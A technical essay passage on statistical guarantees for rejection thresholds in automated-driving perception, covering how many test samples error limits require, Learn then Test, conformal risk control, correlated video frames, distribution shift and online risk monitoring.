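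| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall figure doesn't show how badly the detector did in fog. But the result for fog comes from only 22 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to more than 40%. *CUBICS* adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts for each estimate, so 5 out of 22 becomes 25% instead of 23%. This hardly changes estimates based on thousands of cases, but it prevents extreme conclusions from very few. For example, the only truck in a foggy night scene went undetected, and *CUBICS* estimates the detection rate there at 33%, with very high uncertainty, instead of zero.

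The estimates can also improve during operation. If a car is 80% sure that it is raining and 20% sure that it is dry, *CUBICS* divides an observed failure between the two situations in that proportion. This works only if the car recognises the conditions reasonably well. When *CUBICS* deliberately assigned some results from clear days to foggy dawns, the detector's estimated performance in fog improved even though the detector had not changed.

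The number of situations grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 combinations, more than twice the number of people in the test images. *CUBICS* also counts a missed pedestrian in the distance the same as one directly in front of the car. It acknowledges both problems and suggests weighting errors by severity, though this would require even more data.

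*CUBICS* starts from test results and estimates how reliable one component is, while Pai starts from the permitted risk and derives what the component has to achieve. A complete argument needs both, and the estimate has to satisfy the requirement. These data probably couldn't show that a monitor does so in fog, because 17 missed people are far too few to estimate what share of such misses it would catch.

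### Counting miles instead

Instead of testing components separately, a manufacturer could measure the safety of the whole vehicle on the road. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles this would take. Americans were dying in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. If automated cars had the same death rate, the probability of driving $n$ miles without a death would be about $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $\lambda$ is the death rate per mile. This probability falls to 5% after 275 million miles. A fleet would therefore have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

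At the time, this was a strong argument that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone, and *CUBICS* still cites the study for that point. The distance is more attainable now, as Waymo alone had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. But a single death would raise the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same calculation for injuries requires only about 4 million miles, and a large fleet can compare its injury rate with that of human drivers much sooner.

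Crash statistics are better evidence about the vehicle than any AUROC because they reflect the effects of the fallback, the traffic and how often danger actually arises. However, they apply only to the roads and software for which they were collected, and they don't show how many perception errors the monitor caught. If a manufacturer raises the rejection threshold to avoid needless stops, the cars will accept outputs that they used to reject, and the earlier crash statistics don't show how often those outputs are wrong.

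## What a statistical guarantee on a threshold covers

A manufacturer has to set the rejection threshold on labelled images before the car drives. If it picks the loosest threshold at which the measured selective risk is 1%, the true selective risk will be above 1% about half of the time, because the measured value can err in either direction. Several statistical procedures instead choose a threshold that keeps the true risk within a set limit with a stated confidence. Their guarantees hold for any network and any score, but only on data like the images used to choose the threshold. They also require more independent test examples than the common driving datasets contain.

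### How many tests a limit requires

Suppose the share of wrong labels among the accepted ones is just above a limit $\alpha$. The probability that $n$ independent accepted labels are all correct anyway is then close to $(1-\alpha)^n$. An engineer who wants to approve such a threshold with a probability of at most $\delta$ therefore needs $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$, or

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

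At 95% confidence ($\delta$ = 5%), a limit of 1% requires 299 accepted labels with no errors. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995, and a limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000. Raising the confidence requires far fewer additional labels than tightening the limit. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence increases the requirement for a 1% limit only from 299 to 688. The same formula, with miles in place of labels, gives Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

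These numbers are minimums. One error among the labels raises the requirement for a 1% limit from 299 to 473. Only accepted labels count, so a threshold that rejects half of the images requires twice as many images.

### Searching for the threshold

The formula applies to one threshold chosen in advance. Engineers want to try many and keep the one with the highest coverage, which gives a bad threshold many chances to pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv allow for this in their search through $m$ labelled images:

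1. Sort the images by score and try the threshold in the middle, which accepts about half of them.
2. Count the $n$ accepted images and the $k$ errors among them, and compute an upper bound $b$ on the selective risk.
3. If $b$ is below the limit, try a looser threshold. Otherwise try a stricter one. Each step halves the remaining range.
4. Stop after $\log_2 m$ steps, rounded up, and output the last threshold with its bound.

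The bound $b$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil}$$

The left side is the probability of $k$ errors or fewer if the true error rate were $b$. When $k$ is 0, it reduces to $(1-b)^n$, as in the formula for labels without errors. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of steps corrects for trying more than one threshold, so with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the selective risk is no higher than the bound at every threshold tried, including the last. If the score ranks the images badly, the last bound can still be far from the limit, so the engineer has to check it.

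On CIFAR-10, with a 1% limit on selective risk and a $\delta$ of 0.1%, the procedure used about 5,000 images to choose a threshold, which then accepted 78.6% of separate test images. The selective risk on the test set was 0.92%, and the published bound is 0.99%. That bound seems too low. In the search, the network misclassified about 31 of roughly 3,900 accepted images, and for these counts the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%. A network with a true selective risk of 0.99% would make so few errors about one time in eight, so the result doesn't support 99.9% confidence in the published bound.

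*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses hypothesis tests instead. The engineer lists the candidate thresholds in advance and starts with a strict one, testing the null hypothesis that the selective risk at this threshold is above the limit. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors if the risk were exactly at the limit. If the p-value is at most $\delta$, the threshold passes and the engineer tests the next looser one. The search stops at the first failure and returns the last threshold that passed.

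With this order, there is no need to divide $\delta$ among the tests. The procedure can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

Suppose the limit is 1%, $\delta$ is 5% and a threshold accepts 1,000 images. The threshold passes with four errors (a p-value of about 0.03) but fails with five (about 0.07), so the measured risk has to be 0.4% or less to support a claim of 1%. The search also can't start at a threshold that accepts fewer than 299 images, because it would fail there even with zero errors, and the search would end.

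*Learn then Test* also works for several limits at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to an object detector with separate thresholds for reporting objects, drawing their outlines and naming their categories. Their limits allowed the detector to miss half of the objects in an image on average. The method could in principle handle stricter limits, but only if the detector were good enough to meet them.

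Both procedures give a high-probability guarantee, assuming that the labelled images and all future inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but a poor score leads to lower coverage or no acceptable threshold.

### Guarantees on an average

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the loosest threshold that satisfies

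$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat R$ is the average loss on $n$ labelled images and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The second term treats the next image as if it would turn out as badly as possible. The expected loss on that image is then at most $\alpha$, averaged over all the sets of labelled images that the engineer might have drawn.

A guarantee that holds on average still allows a particular calibration set to produce a threshold that violates the limit. In a medical imaging test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels that a network misses. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the network missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Probably more than 40% of the divisions ended above 10%, although part of this spread comes from measuring the result on only 781 images. A carmaker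 usually installs one threshold in a whole fleet, so a guarantee that the threshold will meet the limit with high probability suits it better than a guarantee about the average over many calibration sets.

The original method also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The remaining error rate meets this requirement because stricter rejection can't add accepted errors. Selective risk, however, can rise. If a threshold accepts 100 labels with two errors and a stricter one removes one correct label, selective risk rises from 2% to 2.02%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their guarantee can fail completely for losses that can rise in this way.

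Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends it to selective risk. An accepted error counts as 1, an accepted correct label as 0 and a rejection as $\alpha$, so the average is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the selective risk is. For $\alpha$ below 0.5, the guaranteed limit then becomes

$$\alpha + \frac{2(1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}$$

where $K$ is the largest number of places by which the threshold moves in the ranking when the engineer leaves out one image. If $n$ is 5,000, $\alpha$ is 1% and $K$ averages 5, the guarantee is 1.2% instead of 1%. A score that ranks errors well tends to keep $K$ small, and engineers can estimate it by resampling their data.

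### A guarantee on a set of labels

Conformal prediction, from which conformal risk control developed, outputs a set of labels instead of a single label. A set such as {pedestrian, cyclist} counts as correct if it contains the true label. The method chooses the threshold for including a label so that a stated share of sets, such as 90%, is correct on average.

*Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) combines conformal prediction sets with abstention. It uses one threshold to build the set and another to reject the input, and chooses the second to maximise the share of unreliable outputs rejected minus the share of reliable ones rejected. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover this rejection threshold. Suppose the guarantee holds and 900 of 1,000 sets contain the true category. If the system rejects 500 inputs whose sets were all correct, only 400 of the remaining 500 sets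 (80%) will contain the true category. Even a correct set may not help a planner much if it lists 20 categories, and some average set sizes in the paper's tests were that large.

The guarantee on the sets also failed in simulated bad weather. Kumar and colleagues tested rain, fog, snow and motion blur at five levels of severity. For three-dimensional object models standing in for lidar data, 92% of the sets contained the correct class in the lightest fog, but only 70% did in the heaviest. The researchers nevertheless write that this share stayed above 84.5% under heavy disturbance. The rejection rate in fog rose from 14% to 37.5% at the fourth level, then fell to 24.5% at the fifth. The 24.5% figure may be a copying error, since the rate for heavy snow is identical. If it is correct, the system rejected fewer inputs at the level where its sets were most often wrong.

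On ImageNet photographs, the system rejected about half of all inputs even at the mildest level of fog. Presumably Kumar and colleagues chose both thresholds on undisturbed images, in which case the conformal guarantee never applied to fog.

### Why frames of one drive are not independent

Scenes in the nuScenes driving dataset last about 20 seconds and have a labelled frame every half second, or about 40 frames each. Eight scenes are therefore enough for the 299 frames that a 1% limit seems to require.

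Suppose the detector gets an object wrong in every frame of one scene in 100 and makes no other errors. Its error rate is 1%. The probability that all eight scenes are free of errors is $0.99^8$, or 92%, but the engineer who treats the 299 frames as independent believes it is 5%. The engineer would need 299 scenes for the claim to hold.

Randomly splitting the frames into one part for choosing the threshold and another for testing it worsens the problem, because neighbouring frames end up in both parts. The test then partly repeats images the engineer has already used.

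### Moving a threshold to another condition

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured how much the choice of unit matters and tested whether a threshold chosen in one condition still meets its limit in another. The second test is relevant to ISO 21448, which requires manufacturers to evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions such as rain.

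They trained four PointPillars networks, which detect objects in lidar data, on KITTI and another four on nuScenes. A car counted as detected if at least three of the four networks found it. The spatial uncertainty score measured how little the networks' boxes overlapped, and the existence uncertainty score was one minus the networks' average confidence. The system rejected every detection whose score was above the threshold.

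The limit applied to the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, computed for each frame and averaged over frames. Patel and Jung set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. They added limits of 5% and 10% only to explore where the data could give an answer. They used *Learn then Test* to select a threshold in one condition, then computed a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections in the other condition. The test has three outcomes:

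- The target is applicable if the whole interval is at or below the limit.
- It is not applicable if the whole interval is above the limit.
- It is not determined if the interval includes values on both sides.

They transferred thresholds in both directions between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain on nuScenes, and between KITTI and nuScenes, which had separate detectors. The median distance of the detections, about 35 metres on KITTI and 21 metres on nuScenes, separated near objects from far ones. They repeated everything with five random splits of the data.

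The KITTI data had 3,769 frames from 45 drives, and the nuScenes data had 6,019 frames from 150 scenes. Only 968 of the nuScenes frames, from 24 scenes, showed rain in daylight. The following table applies the zero-failure formula to the data reserved for testing. The confidence level is 97.5% because the test splits its 5% error probability between the two possible wrong verdicts.

| Test data | Frames | Lowest limit they could support | Sequences | Lowest limit they could support |
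|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, near objects | 1,500 | 0.25% | 21 | 16% |
| nuScenes, near objects | 2,209 | 0.17% | 67 | 5.4% |
| nuScenes, rain | 414 | 0.89% | 9 to 12 | 26% to 34% |

When sample size is counted in sequences, neither dataset was large enough to show that a threshold met any of the target limits. Only 5 of 240 transfers gave a definite outcome, all on nuScenes at the exploratory limit of 10%, where the target was applicable. To show that a threshold meets a 1% limit in rain, an engineer would need at least 299 independent rain recordings to choose the threshold and 368 more to test it.

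With frames as the unit of counting, 168 of the 240 outcomes were definite. At the 1% limit, the spatial threshold selected on nuScenes and applied to KITTI failed in all five divisions of the data. One threshold moved from near to far objects on KITTI failed in one division, and another moved from far to near objects on nuScenes failed in three. No threshold failed in rain at this limit. At the 10% limit, the threshold for at least one score failed in at least four divisions when applied to far objects, and the same was true for rain. Even with frames as the unit, the sample was too small to select any threshold at 0.1% or 0.01%.

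None of the thresholds that passed at 1% kept more than 29% of the correct detections. The spatial threshold from KITTI kept almost none when applied to nuScenes, and passed because a frame without accepted detections counts as error-free. On nuScenes, the rule that three networks must agree had already left detections for only 39.8% of the annotated cars. Keeping 29% of those would leave the planner with roughly one car in nine. A better detector would probably keep more, since Patel and Jung trained the nuScenes networks for only about half the usual time.

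Only some of the failures showed up as changes in AUROC, the usual measure of how well a score ranks errors. The table shows transfers that failed at the 10% limit when Patel and Jung counted frames.

| Threshold moved | Score | AUROC before and after | Wrong detections before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915, 0.845 | 34%, 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729, 0.655 | 19%, 51% |
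| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844, 0.856 | 33%, 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749, 0.905 | 35%, 55% |

In rain, the score ranked detections about as well as before, but more of them were wrong, and the errors were spread differently over the frames. At the transferred threshold, the average share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9% to 17%. The score ranked detections better on KITTI than on nuScenes, but its values were lower overall on KITTI, so a threshold that accepted 8% of the wrong detections on nuScenes accepted about 25% of them on KITTI.

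The failures are somewhat trustworthy even though frames are not independent. When Patel and Jung split the data by whole sequences but still counted each frame separately, the transfers that had failed in at least four splits again failed in at least four. It is less clear that rain caused those failures, because the rain scenes also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic. The passes are weaker evidence, because counting each frame separately makes it too easy to pass.

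Treating each sequence as one independent test is also an approximation. Two scenes cut from the same trip share the weather and the car, so 150 scenes may amount to fewer than 150 independent tests. A long drive past many different cars may contain more information than the single value it contributes. But a better statistical test wouldn't reduce the 299 recordings needed for a 1% limit unless it made further assumptions about how errors are distributed.

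The limit also covers only wrong detections that the system accepts. A stricter threshold reduces these but causes the system to miss more cars, so Patel and Jung recommend a second limit on missed cars.

### A threshold for every condition

A threshold chosen on data from a mix of conditions is valid only for that mix. Suppose 5% of the recordings show rain, and the share of wrong detections is 0.5% in clear weather and 8% in rain. The average is 0.875%, which meets a 1% limit. In a month with 30% rain, the average rises to 2.75%, although neither the detector nor the threshold has changed.

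A separate threshold for rain requires the car to detect rain, and the safety calculation has to include the rain sensor's errors. Each condition also needs its own 299 independent recordings for a 1% limit. Patel and Jung could not select a spatial threshold for rain at 1% in any of their five divisions, even when they counted frames rather than recordings.

Alternatively, the engineer can use one threshold strict enough for every condition, which removes the need for a rain sensor. The engineer must test it separately in each condition and divide $\delta$ by the number of conditions. If it passes in every condition, it is valid for any mix of clear weather and rain, provided each condition looks the same on the road as in the recordings. Patel and Jung tried a common threshold for near and far objects. It never failed, but it kept fewer of the correct nearby detections than a threshold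 chosen only for nearby objects.

### Reweighting the recordings

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the correct label for any given input unchanged. Engineers can still use old recordings under covariate shift if they give more weight to the kinds of images that will be more common on the road than in the recordings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labelled images show rain and the car will spend half its time in rain. Each rain image gets a weight of 5 and each clear image a weight of about 0.56. The weighted images are about as informative as 360 unweighted ones, because the 100 rain images carry half the total weight. Weighting can't correct for missing rain if the recordings contain none.

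Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, add a requirement that earlier guarantees of this kind lack. Their procedure approves a threshold only if it can show that, under the new conditions, selective risk stays below a limit and coverage stays above a minimum. This prevents a threshold from passing only because it rejects almost everything. The procedure checks the risk with labelled data from the old conditions and the coverage with unlabelled data from the new ones.

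In 1,024 simulated settings, the method approved a threshold in 583 when it had the exact weights, and none of the approved thresholds violated a limit. When it had to estimate the weights, it approved only 8, again without a violation. It approved no threshold on a real language task, where a system trained on questions about Wikipedia articles had to answer questions about news articles. The method also needed more labelled data as the requirements approached the best the system could achieve, with about four times as many labels needed each time the remaining margin halved.

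A driving system would have to estimate its weights, so the figure of 8 settings is more relevant. Liu and colleagues also prove that, without further information about the weights, no procedure can match the exact-weight result for every shift of this kind. Their method for estimating the weights assumes that the engineer can divide the inputs into a fixed set of groups within which the weight is constant. Weather and time of day might define such groups, but a new type of lorry wouldn't fit them.

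In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested reweighting outside perception, on quantities such as the strength of concrete. They asked 12 methods for intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Under the hardest shifts, intervals from the 11 methods that always gave an answer contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average. The reweighted method stayed near 95% on the inputs it answered, but it declined to answer 85% of all inputs.

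Using exact weights didn't reduce this share, because too little of the old data resembled the new data. On the concrete data, the few intervals the method gave contained the true value only 67% of the time. Abstaining was reasonable when the new data differed so much from the old, but a car that declined 85% of its inputs would spend most of its time in fallback.

### Abstaining under an arbitrary shift

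PQ learning, named after the training distribution $P$ and the new distribution $Q$, drops the assumption that old and new data overlap. The learner gets labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled ones from $Q$. It keeps every classifier that fits the training labels and rejects inputs from $Q$ on which these classifiers disagree. If the true rule is among the classifiers considered, the system rejects few inputs from $P$ and makes few errors on the inputs it accepts from $Q$, however different $Q$ is.

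Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend this to a system that imitates an expert through a series of decisions, such as driving. The learner gets recordings of the expert's observations and actions in the training environment, but only the observations in the new one. They suggest a company could train on data from its own instrumented cars and use public dashcam footage from a new city, which shows the road but not the driver's steering commands.

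The system follows one policy and compares it with a small set of others that also fit the training data. It stops at the first moment when any of them would act differently. Applying ordinary PQ learning separately to each of $H$ decisions would multiply the number of recordings needed by about $H^2$. Goel and colleagues avoid this by checking the trip as a whole, and prove that the number needed grows with

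$$\frac{\ln |\Pi|}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies considered and $\epsilon$ is the permitted level of both unnecessary stopping and added harm. This version assumes that the expert's choices are deterministic and that the harm on one trip is limited.

Those numbers become very large for neural networks. A network with 85,000 parameters of 32 bits each, about the size of the small traffic sign classifier that Scholz and colleagues used, has a $\ln |\Pi|$ of about 1.9 million. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, the formula gives 19 billion recordings, ignoring constants. Such a network would probably need far fewer in practice, but this theorem doesn't show how many.

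The theorem limits unnecessary stops in the training environment, but it doesn't limit how often the system stops in the new one. Goel and colleagues give the example of a car trained on dry, sunny roads that pulls over in a blizzard. A car that stopped at the first drop of rain in every new city would also satisfy the guarantee. The theory counts harm only until the system stops, so it in effect treats stopping as safe, even in a motorway lane.

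### Checking the risk during operation

All of these methods choose a threshold before the car drives. The system in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps measuring the risk afterwards. It takes a random sample of its most recent inputs, obtains the correct labels and computes an upper bound on the recent error rate. If the bound is above the limit, the system stops giving unchecked outputs and hands over to a fallback until retraining or another measure brings the bound down.

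This guarantee requires no assumption about how conditions change. With a stated probability, the bound holds throughout the period of operation, however often the system checks it. But someone has to label a random sample correctly and within a short time. Labelling only suspicious-looking frames would invalidate the bound. The tests used medical images, drawings, photographs and simulated data, but no driving data.

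Even a good network can lose much of its coverage. Suppose the limit is 1%, the true error rate is 0.8%, and the system labels 1,000 recent inputs. As in the example for *Learn then Test*, the sample supports an error rate below 1% only if it contains four errors or fewer. That would happen only about 10% of the time, so the system would spend most of its time in fallback even though its true error rate met the limit. Lamaakal and colleagues use a bound that has to hold for repeated checks, which generally makes it stricter still.

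The guarantee also concerns the average over a recent period. A car can't use it to catch a mistake about the pedestrian in front of it, because the correct label arrives after the car has passed. A manufacturer could use it across a fleet, for example by having people label a random sample of each day's frames and tightening the threshold if the bound rises. The cars would still use the old threshold in a new kind of fog until enough labels had come back.
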